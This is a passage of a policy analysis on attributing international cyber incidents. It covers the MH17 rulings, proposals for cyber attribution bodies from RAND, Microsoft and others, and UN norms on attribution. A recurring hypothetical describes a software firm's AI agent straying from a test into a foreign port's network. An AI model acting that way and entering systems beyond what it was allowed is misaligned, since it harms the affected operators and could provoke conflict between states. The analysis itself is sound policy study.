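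These rulings are only partly independent of one another. The Strasbourg judges drew on the JIT's investigation and the Hague verdict for the facts about MH17, so an error in the original evidence could have carried over into their ruling. The Russian foreign ministry makes a similar complaint about the ICAO Council in TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, and adds, accurately, that the Council's members represent governments and are not independent judges. But the Hague court had tested the evidence over 32 months with defence lawyers present, and Russia had chances to contest it in Strasbourg and at ICAO. Russia stopped presenting arguments in Strasbourg after March 2022, and it left the ICAO proceedings in 2024, according to *МИД России*, a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ.

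Russia has since taken the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice, where the case was still at the written stage in mid-2026. In 2024, the court had ruled in an earlier case that a treaty against financing terrorism covers funds and not weapons, so it did not decide who was responsible for downing the aircraft. Russia's foreign ministry (*МИД России*) presents that judgment as having rejected the accusation over MH17.

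### Proof without acceptance

Many governments had decided who was responsible long before the JIT announced its findings. The US president said the day after the crash that the missile had come from separatist territory, and by the end of July 2014 the European Union had imposed sanctions on Russia's banks and its oil and arms industries. The JIT's work mattered more for legal attribution, which came later. The Netherlands and Australia formally held Russia responsible in May 2018, the day after the team named the brigade.

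None of this changed Russia's position. *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine* reports that Russia's spokesman called the Strasbourg judgment void. In November 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), Russia still intended to use its appeal to expose the bias of the investigators and courts. Better evidence would probably not have changed this, because accepting the finding would have meant paying compensation and admitting that Russia had sent weapons into a war it claimed to have no part in.

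In 1904 Russia admitted firing and disputed only the reason, so a commission could find that its admiral had made an honest mistake. The Hague judges also thought the attack on MH17 was a mistake, in that the crew had meant to hit a military aircraft. Russia could not use this finding because it denied that the launcher had been there at all, and a state that begins with a complete denial gives up the chance to plead an accident later.

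A joint team could do better in the case where a software firm's AI agent accidentally entered the network of a port in country A, if country B joined the team. B's police could seize the firm's logs under their own law and pass them directly to A's investigators. People in A might distrust evidence from B, as Russia distrusted evidence from Ukraine, so officers from other member countries would have to check it.

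## Proposals for an international cyber attribution body, 2014 to 2019

Governments set up the Dogger Bank commission and the MH17 team to investigate one incident each. Between 2014 and 2019, Microsoft and several groups of researchers proposed permanent attribution bodies for cyber incidents. None of the proposed bodies exists today.

The main argument for a permanent body is that attackers reuse their tools. In *Stateless Attribution*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) explain that investigators often recognise an intruder by code, servers or even spelling mistakes from earlier intrusions. The international team that investigated the 2010 sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan* disbanded when the case was over. A cyber team that did the same would lose the records needed for the next case. A permanent body could also agree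 on common names for hacker groups, which security firms and governments each name differently, and on a common scale of confidence.

### The first designs and the dispute over government members

The earliest proposal came out of a NATO workshop in Stockholm in March 2014. *Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace*, a report by Healey, Mallery and colleagues for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explored ways to stop states from misreading one another's activities online. One of its ideas was a multilateral council for attribution and adjudication. According to Davis and colleagues, the council would reach a "consensus attribution of illegal cyber campaigns by states" and settle the disputes that followed. It might also have had a role in enforcement. If consensus required every member government to agree, an accused member or one of its allies could have blocked any finding.

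Microsoft modeled its 2016 plan on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear commitments that states have made by treaty. No such treaty covered cyber operations, and the United States had said it would not support one.

The Atlantic Council and Microsoft both proposed including governments in the body. Microsoft then sponsored a RAND study of the idea, and RAND advised against having any government members. Davis and colleagues argued in the study that governments often base accusations on secret intelligence, which outsiders cannot check, and accuse one another when it suits them politically. They also argued that government members would try to shape the findings to serve their own interests and would steer the body away from any incident that might expose their own hacking.

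Some of the cases in RAND's report support this argument. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on the film studio Sony Pictures but gave only general reasons, withholding the evidence to protect its sources and methods. Some security specialists doubted the conclusion. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for a power cut in 2015 before the energy ministry had set up its commission of inquiry. Leaving governments out also meant that companies and universities could start work without waiting for the major cyber powers to agree on a design, which might take many years or never happen.

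Davis and colleagues thought that private investigators had already shown they could identify attackers without governments, and cited the Sony case as an example. But the coalition of security firms that studied the Sony attack identified only a group of hackers, which it called Lazarus. It did not accuse North Korea and left open whether any government was behind the group, which would be the central question in a diplomatic crisis.

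The most direct objection came from a reader of the blog of the Internet Governance Project, a research group that had summarised RAND's report there. The reader called the separation from governments naive, because investigators need subpoenas to compel people to hand over evidence and perjury penalties to deter them from lying, and only governments can provide these. But, as the MH17 case showed, government membership would supply these powers only in countries that chose to cooperate. Another reader worried more about pressure from the host country, and suggested a Swiss association of computer emergency response teams (CERTs, which handle security incidents for a country or organisation) with the same immunity from Swiss law as the Red Cross.

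### Why Microsoft changed its model

Microsoft gave up the intergovernmental model at about the time RAND published its report in June 2017. A commenter on the blog noted that the company now wanted a non-governmental organisation, citing an article from May 2017. In the new version, described in Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, most members would be experts in computer forensics and related fields. They could consult government experts when necessary, but no government could veto a report.

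The paper does not mention the earlier plan, so Microsoft's reasons can only be inferred. It emphasises that evidence of an attack is usually spread among technology companies, telecommunications operators and victims, and that private firms had become much better at analysing it. It also criticises the lack of any organisation that can give a politically neutral account of the facts when one state accuses a rival. An agency run by rival states would have struggled to provide one. The new model also needed no treaty and gave a much larger role to companies such as Microsoft, which RAND listed among the possible members of its own proposed body.

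### RAND's procedure, from request to publication

Davis and colleagues called their proposed body the Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Companies, universities and research institutes would supply 20 to 40 experts in computer security, law or international policy.

Only a victim could ask the Consortium for an investigation. This rule would protect the victim's privacy, and the investigators would need the victim's permission to examine its network anyway. The victim is not always obvious. In the Ukrainian power cut, it could have been the electricity control centre, the government, the customers who lost power or the makers of the equipment. The Consortium would decide who was entitled to apply.

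The Consortium would be free to turn requests down. The model is the US Supreme Court, which receives 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a year and hears about 80. Four of its nine judges are enough to accept a case, and a similar rule would let a minority of the Consortium's members put an incident on the agenda. Members would consider how many people and systems the attack had affected, how much economic or reputational harm it had done, and whether they had the money, time and skills to investigate.

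Once the Consortium accepted a case, the victim would give investigators access to its network and log files under a confidentiality agreement. Network operators, independent researchers and governments could volunteer further evidence. A small team, often of fewer than ten people, would do most of the forensic work. Members would analyse the evidence separately at first, partly so that companies would not have to reveal their methods to competitors, and would give less weight to clues that an attacker could easily fake. Members outside the team would look for weaknesses in the initial findings. If members disagreed, they would record majority and minority opinions.

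The finding would identify whoever was responsible and state a confidence level. The Consortium would need written standards for these findings, like those of the US intelligence agencies, which require analysts to separate facts from assumptions and point out missing evidence. If the members could not reach a confident conclusion, they could declare that the case required government intelligence.

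Before publishing, the Consortium would send its main findings to the parties concerned and give them a fixed period to reply or submit more evidence. It would then publish its conclusion with the technical details, and could rate the severity and sophistication of the attack. It would not recommend a punishment or refer the case to a court, although a victim or a government could use the report to do so. RAND set no time limit for the investigation itself.

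How to fund the Consortium remained an open question. Charities could pay at first while it sought long-term money from an organisation of states such as the United Nations, but governments would then be funding a body that RAND had taken care to exclude them from joining. Alternatively, technology and telecommunications companies could share the cost.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft as a test case

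In February 2016 thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent false payment instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept an account. The instructions travelled over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. The thieves tried to take $951 million and obtained $101 million before the New York bank stopped them. The $20 million that went to Sri Lanka was recoverable, but most of the $81 million that went to the Philippines was still missing when RAND described the case in 2017.

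Suppose the central bank had applied to the Consortium. The size of the theft and the threat to international payments would have made the case a strong candidate. The bank could have supplied its logs and copies of the malicious software. The experts would have found a file-wiping function in the software that also appeared in the Sony attack. They could also have searched earlier cases for the thieves' unusual misspellings, such as "fandation" for "foundation". They would probably have concluded, as the security firm Symantec did in May 2016, that the software was linked to the Lazarus group.

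The evidence would have been much thinner for the theft itself. Private investigators reported at least three intruders in the central bank's network and linked only one of them to Lazarus. The Consortium would therefore have had to show which intruder sent the payment instructions. The victim's logs might have shown this, but if the intruder had deleted them, the Consortium would have needed records from SWIFT and the New York bank. Following the money would have required records from banks in the Philippines. None of these institutions would have been obliged to help.

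The largest gap in the attribution was between Lazarus and the North Korean state. Many people suspected ordinary criminals because the motive appeared to be money, and Bangladeshi officials accused a range of state and non-state suspects. US intelligence officials suggested in March 2017 that North Korea was involved but published no evidence, and the Consortium could not have made them publish any. Even if it had learned that the hackers were North Korean, it would still have had to find out whether they were stealing on the state's orders or for themselves.

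The Consortium would probably have expressed high confidence in its findings about the software and less in those about who moved the money, and declared that only government intelligence could show whether a state was involved. Private firms had reached about the same point by mid-2016. The Consortium could have made their conclusions more credible by having experts from competing companies and countries check them, but it would have had little new evidence about state involvement.

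### Companies, academics or a court

In *Cyberattack Attribution*, a 2017 report from a student research programme at the University of Washington, Collins, Evans and colleagues gave business an even larger role than RAND did. They studied 23 existing organisations and investigations, including Greenpeace and the MH17 inquiry, and designed a body run and financed by companies. A council of company representatives would choose cases by a two-thirds vote and appoint a committee of technical and geopolitical experts to investigate them. A separate committee of independent academics and researchers would review the work, and the council would then vote on whether to publish.

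The body would draw on a shared store of data from its member companies and accept anonymous leaks through SecureDrop, a system that newspapers use to protect their sources. Governments could contribute "tearlines", versions of intelligence reports without the most sensitive details. Collins and colleagues promised to publish all the evidence behind each finding, but this is hard to reconcile with these sources. Publishing a leaked document might expose the person who leaked it. If the body relied on a tearline, outsiders would have to trust an intelligence agency's summary, the problem that had led the team to exclude governments.

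The Washington team's case for company neutrality is also weak. The team expected market pressure to keep the members honest, since companies want their customers to trust the internet. Davis and colleagues trusted the market less. A security firm can win customers by publishing a dramatic accusation quickly, and its competitors have a motive to dispute it. Firms also have political connections. Critics had accused the Russian company Kaspersky Lab of ignoring suspected Russian attacks, and the CIA's investment fund had helped finance the American company FireEye. The team's suggested members included Sberbank and Sinopec, which are owned mainly by the Russian and Chinese states.

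RAND proposed a mixed membership that might include American, Russian and Chinese companies, so that no single government could easily control the group. But some victims would be reluctant to ask it to investigate. An American government agency, for example, would have to let experts from Kaspersky or the Chinese company Huawei examine its network.

The Egmont Group is evidence against private membership, although Collins and colleagues used it as a model for such membership. It connects 152 government units that investigate money laundering and the financing of terrorism. These units have good information because banks, casinos and others must report suspicious transactions to them. A voluntary association of companies would have no comparable power to require reports.

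In 2018, Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, including the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, wrote *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution* for the Internet Governance Project. They wanted a transnational institution independent of any one government, and pursued the idea of a network of academics. They were especially concerned with fair procedure. When American prosecutors charge foreign hackers, they present their evidence to a grand jury in private, and the accused cannot answer it. The group also examined 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018. Private organisations, including news media, were alone in publicly attributing 48 of them, governments were alone in attributing 15, and both attributed seven. Nobody had publicly attributed the remaining 12. The large private share supports RAND's view that attribution does not always need a government, but the sample came from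 a list of state-sponsored incidents, so it reveals little about how well anyone recognises incidents that are not state-sponsored.

In *Increasing International Cooperation in Cybersecurity and Adapting Cyber Norms* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2018), Chernenko, Demidov and Lukyanov proposed creating an international cyber court or a similar form of arbitration within five years. A government would present evidence that another had hacked it, the accused government would reply, and independent experts would try to verify both accounts. They suggested that the court could settle the dispute between the United States and Russia over the 2016 American election. The court would need recognition from all parties, and Russia denied the hacking itself, whereas in the Dogger Bank incident of 1904 it had admitted firing on British trawlers.

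The table compares RAND's Consortium with the company-run body, Microsoft's later model and the court.

| | RAND's Consortium | University of Washington | Microsoft's later model | Cyber court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 20–40 experts from companies, universities and institutes | Companies, which appoint the investigators | Mainly forensic experts | Independent experts |
| Who may request a case | The victim | Nobody; the companies choose | Not stated | A government that accuses another |
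| Access to evidence | The victim's network and voluntary contributions | Members' data, leaks and tearlines | Agreements with technology firms | Whatever the two sides present |
| Standard of confidence | A confidence level with each finding | Lower than in a criminal trial | Not stated | Not stated |
| Publication | Every finding, with technical details | The report and all its evidence | Data and findings, after peer review | Not stated |
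| Funding | Charities or technology companies | Members' fees: about $40 million in the first year, then $30 million a year | Not stated | Not stated |
| Enforcement | None | None | None; governments decide | Not stated |

### Whether any of them could find that no state was responsible

In the earlier example of the firm in country B whose AI agent strays into a port's network in country A, an attribution body could help only if it accepted the case.

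The University of Washington's proposed body would cover "major state-sponsored cyberattacks", so it would probably never receive an incident unless the companies assumed that a state was involved before anyone had investigated. Collins and colleagues also said the investigators' main task was to determine a nation state's responsibility and motive, and expected them to base their judgment on incriminating evidence. That leaves little room for a report that clears a government. The Atlantic Council's plan is similarly limited, since its council would attribute illegal campaigns by states.

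Microsoft's wording was slightly wider. Its organisation would examine suspected state-backed attacks, so it could take the port's case for as long as A suspected B. But it would accept only the most significant attacks, such as those on power and water supplies, the financial system or the core of the internet. A port might qualify as critical infrastructure, but the intrusion at Hugging Face probably would not have met the threshold. Microsoft also did not explain what the organisation would publish if its experts decided that a suspected state attack was not in fact a state attack.

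RAND's Consortium would suit the port better, because a victim could apply without alleging that a state was responsible. The investigators could name a company, a criminal or an AI agent as the cause. But they might reject the case if the agent had done little damage, even if A and B were close to a confrontation over it. Only the victim could apply, so neither B's government nor the firm could request an investigation to clear its name, and there would be no investigation if the port preferred to avoid publicity.

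If the Consortium did accept the case and the firm volunteered its logs, the investigators might conclude with moderate confidence that no government was involved, although they could not rule out a secret instruction from B's intelligence service. Without the logs, the most likely outcome is a declaration that the experts need government intelligence, as in the Bangladesh case.

The cyber court could reject an accusation outright, which would help B. But it would hear only disputes between governments, so it could not begin until A had accused B. By then A's ministers would have committed themselves in public and would be embarrassed to withdraw the charge. The ruling might also leave the cause of the incident unexplained, since the court's experts would only have to decide whether the case against B was sound. The Council on Foreign Relations paper also recommended a ban on cyber weapons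 that operate without human involvement, because they could harm people in uninvolved countries. It did not discuss how the court should treat an automated attack that no government had ordered.

Grindal and colleagues also describe an American proposal, by Rosenzweig and Shackelford, for a National Cyber Safety Board. It would investigate the causes of an incident, such as a security flaw or a human error, without explicitly attributing the incident to anyone. Such a board could take the port's case on the first day and report that an AI agent had strayed from a test, whether or not anyone had accused a government. But it would be a national agency. B might welcome a finding that cleared it if the port were American, but if the agent had come from an American firm, the port's government would have to accept the findings of an agency of the country it suspected.

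## Why no attribution body was built

A research project at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem asked officials and experts why governments had not set up any of the proposed bodies. Its organisers, the international lawyers Yuval Shany and Michael Schmitt, concluded that the states best able to support such a body had little use for one.

### The Hebrew University project

The Dutch foreign ministry and the university's cyber security research centre paid for the work. Shany and Schmitt worked with four colleagues, including Dan Efrony, formerly the Israeli army's chief lawyer. *The Prospects for an International Attribution Mechanism for Cyber Operations* sets out the hypothesis they began with, that victims could respond to an attack lawfully and with political legitimacy if they could publicly rely on a credible finding. The team then held workshops with diplomats and other officials,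 academics and technology executives. The workshops covered standards of proof, private investigators, weapons inspections, and the way the European Union and NATO make joint accusations.

Shany and Schmitt report that states with significant cyber capabilities had little interest in an international attribution body. These states believed they could deter attackers and hold them to account with their own investigators, offensive tools, alliances and sanctions. Countries with less technology and less diplomatic weight were more open to the idea, especially as a way to shame states that attacked them.

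The finding comes from discussions, not a survey of governments. The participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot tell which governments the finding describes. Shany and Schmitt call their explanations tentative, but they support creating a body themselves, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the lack of interest. One of the speakers, Isabella Brunner, saw a similar division between strong and weak states in talks at the United Nations.

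Several participants in a January 2020 workshop at Chatham House in London questioned whether cyber operations had an attribution problem at all, according to the summary in *International Accountability Mechanisms* (Kenny, 2020). Attackers make mistakes during long operations, and anyone who carefully collects the published evidence can learn a good deal about who they are.

### Governments and companies that already attribute

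A strong state can combine forensic work with intercepted communications and spies, and can ask allies or a security firm for help. It would gain little from a body with less access to evidence. Shany and Schmitt add that RAND's private consortium was unlikely to appeal to governments because they would have had limited influence over it and could buy comparable investigations from companies.

A strong state can still want outside confirmation. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain sought it from the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. But the OPCW already existed, so Britain did not have to persuade its rivals to create it.

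Existing attributors serve weak states less well as a substitute for an attribution body. If a weak state relies on evidence from an ally or a security firm, other countries may dismiss its accusation as politically biased or driven by profit. Redundancy is the explanation that best fits the pattern Shany and Schmitt found, but it does not explain why the weaker states did not build a body on their own.

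### Sources and methods

One reason is that a body without the strong states would often lack the decisive evidence. Efrony argues in *An International Attribution Mechanism* that technical findings are usually not enough to hold a state responsible, and that investigators almost always need intelligence as well. The governments that have this intelligence are reluctant to share it. Britain and the United States maintain that they have no legal duty to publish the evidence behind an accusation. Governments most often justify such secrecy by the need to protect sources and methods.

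A body could still receive evidence in confidence. After the Salisbury poisoning, the OPCW published only a summary and sent the full report to its member states. The European Union's intelligence centre analyses material from member governments, which then decide for themselves whether to accuse anyone. Such arrangements require trust, and participants at Chatham House thought this limits how many states can join a collective accusation. An American agency would be unlikely to give its best intelligence to a body with Russian members, even if the body promised to keep it confidential.

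Secrecy explains why an international body would struggle to connect hackers with a government. It is a weaker explanation for why no body exists to check only the technical evidence, because much of that evidence comes from victims and companies.

### Freedom to act and to stay silent

Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, examined eleven prominent cyber operations in which a state was suspected. In five of them the victim's government never officially accused the suspect, and the German government's statements about the hacking of its parliament were somewhat uncertain. Governments may keep quiet because an accusation could embarrass them, reveal how well they defend their networks, or create pressure at home to retaliate. A government that invokes international law also commits itself to an interpretation that others could later apply to its own conduct.

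In *Is it Time to Regulate Cyber Conflicts?*, Efrony (2018) describes a vicious cycle. States that are active in cyberspace stay silent or ambiguous to keep their freedom to operate. This prevents binding rules from taking shape, and without rules or accountability, damaging operations increase. Efrony argues that ambiguity benefits the most capable states, which will not give up their advantage voluntarily. Governments were just as ambiguous about the international agency that Microsoft's president proposed in February 2017. More than a year later, none had publicly supported or opposed the idea.

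Some states in the Hebrew University study also thought that clearer law would restrain governments that respect it without restraining their adversaries.

An attribution body could leave victims free to stay silent. RAND's consortium would have acted only at a victim's request, and Efrony wanted victim states to invite the investigators. But once a government had asked for an investigation, it could no longer choose whom to name or when. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* explains why governments value that choice. It treats a public accusation as a trade-off that depends on the intrusion, the wider political situation and the positions of allies. Australia declared in 2020 that it would attribute unlawful cyber activities to other states "in its sole discretion", according to CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. The European Union calls attribution a sovereign political decision.

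Governments have meanwhile made more public accusations. Efrony and Shany's cases already suggested this rise, and *The Attribution Dividend*, from the German research institute SWP, describes a surge that extends to some espionage and to criminal groups. If a preference for silence had been the main obstacle to an international body, demand for one should have grown. Instead, governments made more accusations themselves, alone or with allies. They seem to care more about controlling accusations than about avoiding them.

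### Findings against one's own operations

A government that fears exposure is unlikely to admit it, so the evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Efrony told the Chatham House workshop that an attribution body's findings could be used against Western states as well as against Russia and China. He cited the nuclear test ban treaty, which has a scientific system for detecting explosions. The United States and China had not ratified it, and he took this as a sign that they wanted to keep a strategic advantage. The comparison is loose, because ratification would oblige both countries to give up testing, whereas an attribution body would only make their hacking easier to expose.

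Shany and Schmitt note that arms control inspections also give governments a way to refute unfounded allegations. Efrony reports that states accused of cyberattacks have sometimes demanded a place in a joint investigation. Such a demand may be sincere, but a guilty government could make it too, to gain time or learn what its accuser knows. A state that regularly hacks others would also expect true findings to hurt it more than being cleared of false accusations would help it.

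The fear is plausible, and it would affect the strongest states most. The workshops don't show how much it mattered compared with those states' wish to control their own accusations.

### Doubts about neutrality

Participants in the Hebrew University project objected that a council of states could become politicised. Microsoft's 2016 plan mixed public and private members, and participants thought governments might not want to share decisions about state responsibility with private experts. Some people also distrusted Microsoft's motives.

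Kenny warned that, without the key states, a body on the OPCW model might become "the face of political attributions made by Western states". In EuRepoC, a database of cyber incidents, most attributions come from actors in democracies. A body that began by checking existing accusations would therefore mostly check accusations from democracies, and the accused countries could call it biased from the start.

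Efrony's answer was to recruit experts from different countries and continents on professional merit, and to exclude anyone working for a government at the time. In 2018 the ICT for Peace Foundation in Switzerland proposed a network of independent organisations that would review one another's attributions. Some legal experts have also cooperated across political divides. Chen and colleagues belong to a Sino-European group that looks for points of agreement and disagreement on the law, partly to build trust for talks involving officials. The group works on general legal questions, though, and has not had to agree on who carried out a particular attack.

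Even the OPCW is not acceptable to everyone it accuses. Russia rejects its findings on Syria, but other countries still use them. Doubts about a cyber body's neutrality would limit its influence over the accused state more than its usefulness to everyone else.

### Access to evidence and money

The international bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites depend on states' cooperation. States created them anyway, so the lack of power to compel evidence cannot by itself explain why no cyber body exists. That lack of power would still make a cyber body's findings less reliable, especially when the important records were in the suspected country.

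One possible remedy is to make the accused state prove its innocence if it alone has the evidence. Yaël Ronen, another member of the Hebrew University team, reviewed how courts have treated this idea. The International Court of Justice rejected it in 1949 and again in 2004. Human rights courts come closer to accepting it in cases of enforced disappearance, where they expect the state to credibly explain what happened to the missing person. Ronen saw a problem with a general reversal of the burden of proof in cyber cases, since the accused state would have to prove that it had not done something.

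Cost is a less convincing explanation, and Shany and Schmitt do not list it among their reasons. The University of Washington team budgeted $40 million for the first year of its company-run body, which would be a large sum for charities. In Afonso (2026), *Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees*, the Internet Society Foundation promises $3.85 million over two years to 14 nonprofits, or about $137,500 a year each. Governments and large companies could afford much more. Efrony put the direct damage from NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, at almost $1 billion for just three companies.

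### The CyberPeace Institute

Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation did fund a new organisation, the CyberPeace Institute, which they announced on 26 September 2019 (The Covai Post, 2019). It was an independent non-governmental organisation in Geneva. A former official of Europol, the European Union's police agency, led it, and Microsoft's president sat on its executive board. According to Microsoft, its functions were to help vulnerable victims, promote responsible behaviour, and facilitate "the collective analysis, research, and investigation of cyberattacks".

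The last of these resembled the work of an attribution body, and Kenny thought at the time that the private sector was probably best suited to that role. Shany and Schmitt were more cautious, although Schmitt sat on the Institute's advisory board. They described the Institute as a source of information that could help others attribute attacks.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the CyberPeace Institute recorded 1,998 cyberattacks and operations in 16 months, affecting organisations in 50 countries. It wrote in Foreign Policy that it had originally tracked them to enforce accountability. Yet its *Data & Methodology* placed the analysis of harm "at the heart" of its work. Computer Weekly later listed its core services as supporting non-governmental organisations, documenting harm and putting pressure on people with the power to change things.

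The Institute now calls itself Protect.ngo and mainly gives nonprofits free cybersecurity help, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *When Cyberattacks Target the Helpers*. Its chief executive told Xarxanet, a Catalan website for nonprofits, that more than 1,800 volunteers had helped protect over 700 organisations. He valued their work in 2025 at $9.5 million. Protect.ngo still tracks the harm that attacks cause and plans to connect technical investigations with research on disinformation, but it does not offer governments a procedure for establishing who attacked them.

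The chief executive said the new name reflected the organisation's operational focus, but he did not discuss why collective investigation had become less prominent. The obstacles to an attribution body may explain this. A charity can repair a hospital's network, or count the appointments the hospital cancelled, without knowing who attacked it. To blame a government, the charity would usually need intelligence that it could not obtain.

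### When no state directed the agent

Some of these obstacles are weaker in the example of the port in country A. B's government did not order the AI agent's intrusion, so it may want an independent finding that clears it. It would still have reason to be cautious, because the investigators might conclude that it had supervised the firm badly, or might discover secret work that the firm does for B's security services.

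Secret intelligence is also less necessary, because the firm's logs might show what did happen. This partly answers Ronen's concern about proving a negative, although a guilty government would also welcome a finding that blamed the agent.

Even a strong state might find an attribution body useful here, since it would need those logs too. If A's intelligence service had already read them by breaking into the firm's servers, A would probably not want to reveal how it knew the intrusion was an accident.

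The firm's interests may differ from those of its government. Its logs could expose it to claims from the port, show customers that its safeguards had failed, and reveal trade secrets to competitors. Efrony expected technology companies to cooperate with an international agency because this would increase their customers' confidence. That argument is good when a company helps investigate someone else's attack, but much weaker when its own product caused the damage. He also warned that uncooperative companies might face regulation. B's government could go further and order the firm to produce its logs, if B's law allowed this, but it might hesitate if the firm was important to its economy or armed forces.

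Efrony wanted an attribution body to concentrate on politically motivated attacks and leave out private hacking. He reasoned that if states could agree on the political cases, they could deal with other threats much more easily. AI incidents may be a more realistic place to start. A body limited to incidents that both governments believed were accidental would not threaten either government's secret operations. It would also follow the advice of workshop participants who wanted the proposals to serve more specific needs.

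Such a body would still need to work faster than its advocates have envisaged. In the port example, A could retaliate on day 10. Participants at Chatham House did not expect an attribution mechanism to support an immediate response, and Efrony suggested interim findings only for investigations that lasted more than three months.

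## Attribution in the United Nations cyber negotiations

Governments have agreed at the United Nations on voluntary guidance for deciding whom to blame for a cyber incident, but they have never agreed to create an attribution body. The guidance is vague in places because every government in the negotiations had to accept it. They have also set up a directory that helps officials in one country reach their counterparts in another.

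### Two formats and the failure of 2017

The UN has negotiated on cyber security in two main formats. In a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), experts from a limited number of states draft a report for the General Assembly. An Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) is open to every member state. Both work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six GGE rounds since 2004 and two OEWG rounds. Only four of the GGE rounds ended with an agreed report, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021.

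The GGE round that ended in 2017 failed because states disagreed about what a victim may do once it has decided who attacked it. The United States wanted the report to confirm that the law on self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict applies to cyber operations. Cuba objected that this would legitimise sanctions and even military action by states that merely claimed to be victims. The dispute also involved attribution, because a government that distrusts its rivals' accusations has good reason to oppose rules that make those accusations easier to act on. The General Assembly then ran two groups in parallel, the first OEWG, sponsored by Russia, and another GGE, sponsored by the United States. Both produced agreed reports in 2021.

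The 2021 experts got past the disagreement by wording their report carefully. It notes an "inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law" without calling it self-defence. It also refers to the principles of the law of armed conflict, but adds that doing so "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict".

### The agreed wording

| Report | Negotiated by | What it added on attribution |
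|---|---|---|
| GGE, 2013 | Selected states | A warning about mistaken attribution and unintended escalation |
| GGE, 2015 | Selected states | Victims should consider all relevant information and substantiate accusations; the origin of traffic may not be enough to blame a state |
| OEWG, 2021 | All states | Acceptance of the 2015 norms by every member state |
| GGE, 2021 | Selected states | Factors to weigh, and steps for notifying and consulting the other state |
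| OEWG, 2025 | All states | Nothing new; it reaffirms the earlier reports |

*Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security Existing and potential threats* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the 2013 warning. Under the main norm, which dates from 2015, states should consider all relevant information about an incident, including the larger context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the consequences.

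The 2021 experts' report says that a victim state should consider the technical features of the incident, its scale and impact, its bearing on international peace, and the results of any consultation with the other state. The report does not rank these factors, and it still leaves the standard of proof open. A government could follow the guidance conscientiously and still accuse the wrong country, and a guilty government could always complain that its accuser had not considered everything.

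*Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the norm to a Russian proposal and interprets it as groundwork for objecting to any accusation against a state. That may well have been the motive, but the same caution also protects a government that had nothing to do with an intrusion launched from its territory. CSIS considers the approach prudent. It also regards the norms as having been politically binding since 2021, although the UN reports describe them as voluntary and non-binding.

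Under the guidance, a victim state should notify the state from whose territory the activity appears to come. That state should acknowledge the notification and make "every reasonable effort" to help establish whether anyone has committed an internationally wrongful act. Notifying a state does not imply that it is responsible, and its acknowledgement does not imply that it agrees with the contents of the notification.

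In the example of the stray AI agent at the port, A could therefore write to B on day 4, when the port's staff notice the intrusion. A would not have to accuse anyone, and B could reply without admitting anything. But the guidance sets no deadline for a useful answer. It also allows for states being unable to monitor everything on their territory, so B could take weeks to find the firm and still claim to have followed the guidance.

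The language does not fully fit accidents. Under the law of state responsibility, only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act of this kind, and the guidance on consultation refers to "malicious" activity. If an agent entered the port by mistake, and no person or government intended it to, the incident may be neither a wrongful act nor malicious activity. B could use this as an excuse not to investigate. A could reply that the norm on considering all relevant information applies to "ICT incidents" (ICT stands for information and communications technologies), a term broad enough to include accidents.

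The 2021 experts recommended that future UN work consider how to build a common understanding of attribution. The second OEWG's final report (UN, 2025) contained no wording of its own on attribution, and the 2021 guidance is still the most detailed that governments have agreed on at the UN.

### What governments want

None of these agreements provides for a central attribution body. CSIS interviewed officials in a range of countries and reports that most major powers would find one unacceptable because they see it as their sovereign right to decide who attacked them. This supports the Hebrew University team's conclusion that strong states had little interest in such a body.

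CSIS also describes discussions with organisations that had considered doing the work themselves. They were willing to name weak states such as North Korea, or criminals who were not working for a state, but would not commit to naming China or the United States if the evidence led there. This reluctance could be a problem even when no state caused an incident, because a finding that a major power was innocent would carry little weight if it came from investigators who would never accuse one.

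Governments differ more over evidence. The United States and the European Union both let the accuser decide how much to reveal. At a UN meeting in July 2026, the Dutch delegate complained that states use proxies to keep their involvement deniable, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Romania's delegate told the same meeting that her country and its allies had just condemned hostile activities by groups "controlled by the Russian Federation", according to another UN transcript. She described a pattern of cooperation between Russian state institutions and private groups, but did not discuss the evidence of control in her short speech.

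Russia would prefer a treaty. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information security association NAIIS, reports that the Russian delegation again pressed for legally binding agreements. NAIIS wants these to reflect the ideas in a proposed UN convention. A treaty could in principle give inspectors the legal basis that Microsoft's 2016 plan lacked, but NAIIS does not mention inspectors or any other way of checking who carried out an attack. China had earlier joined Russia and four Central Asian states in proposing an international code of conduct for information security, which the 2021 experts noted in their report but did not adopt.

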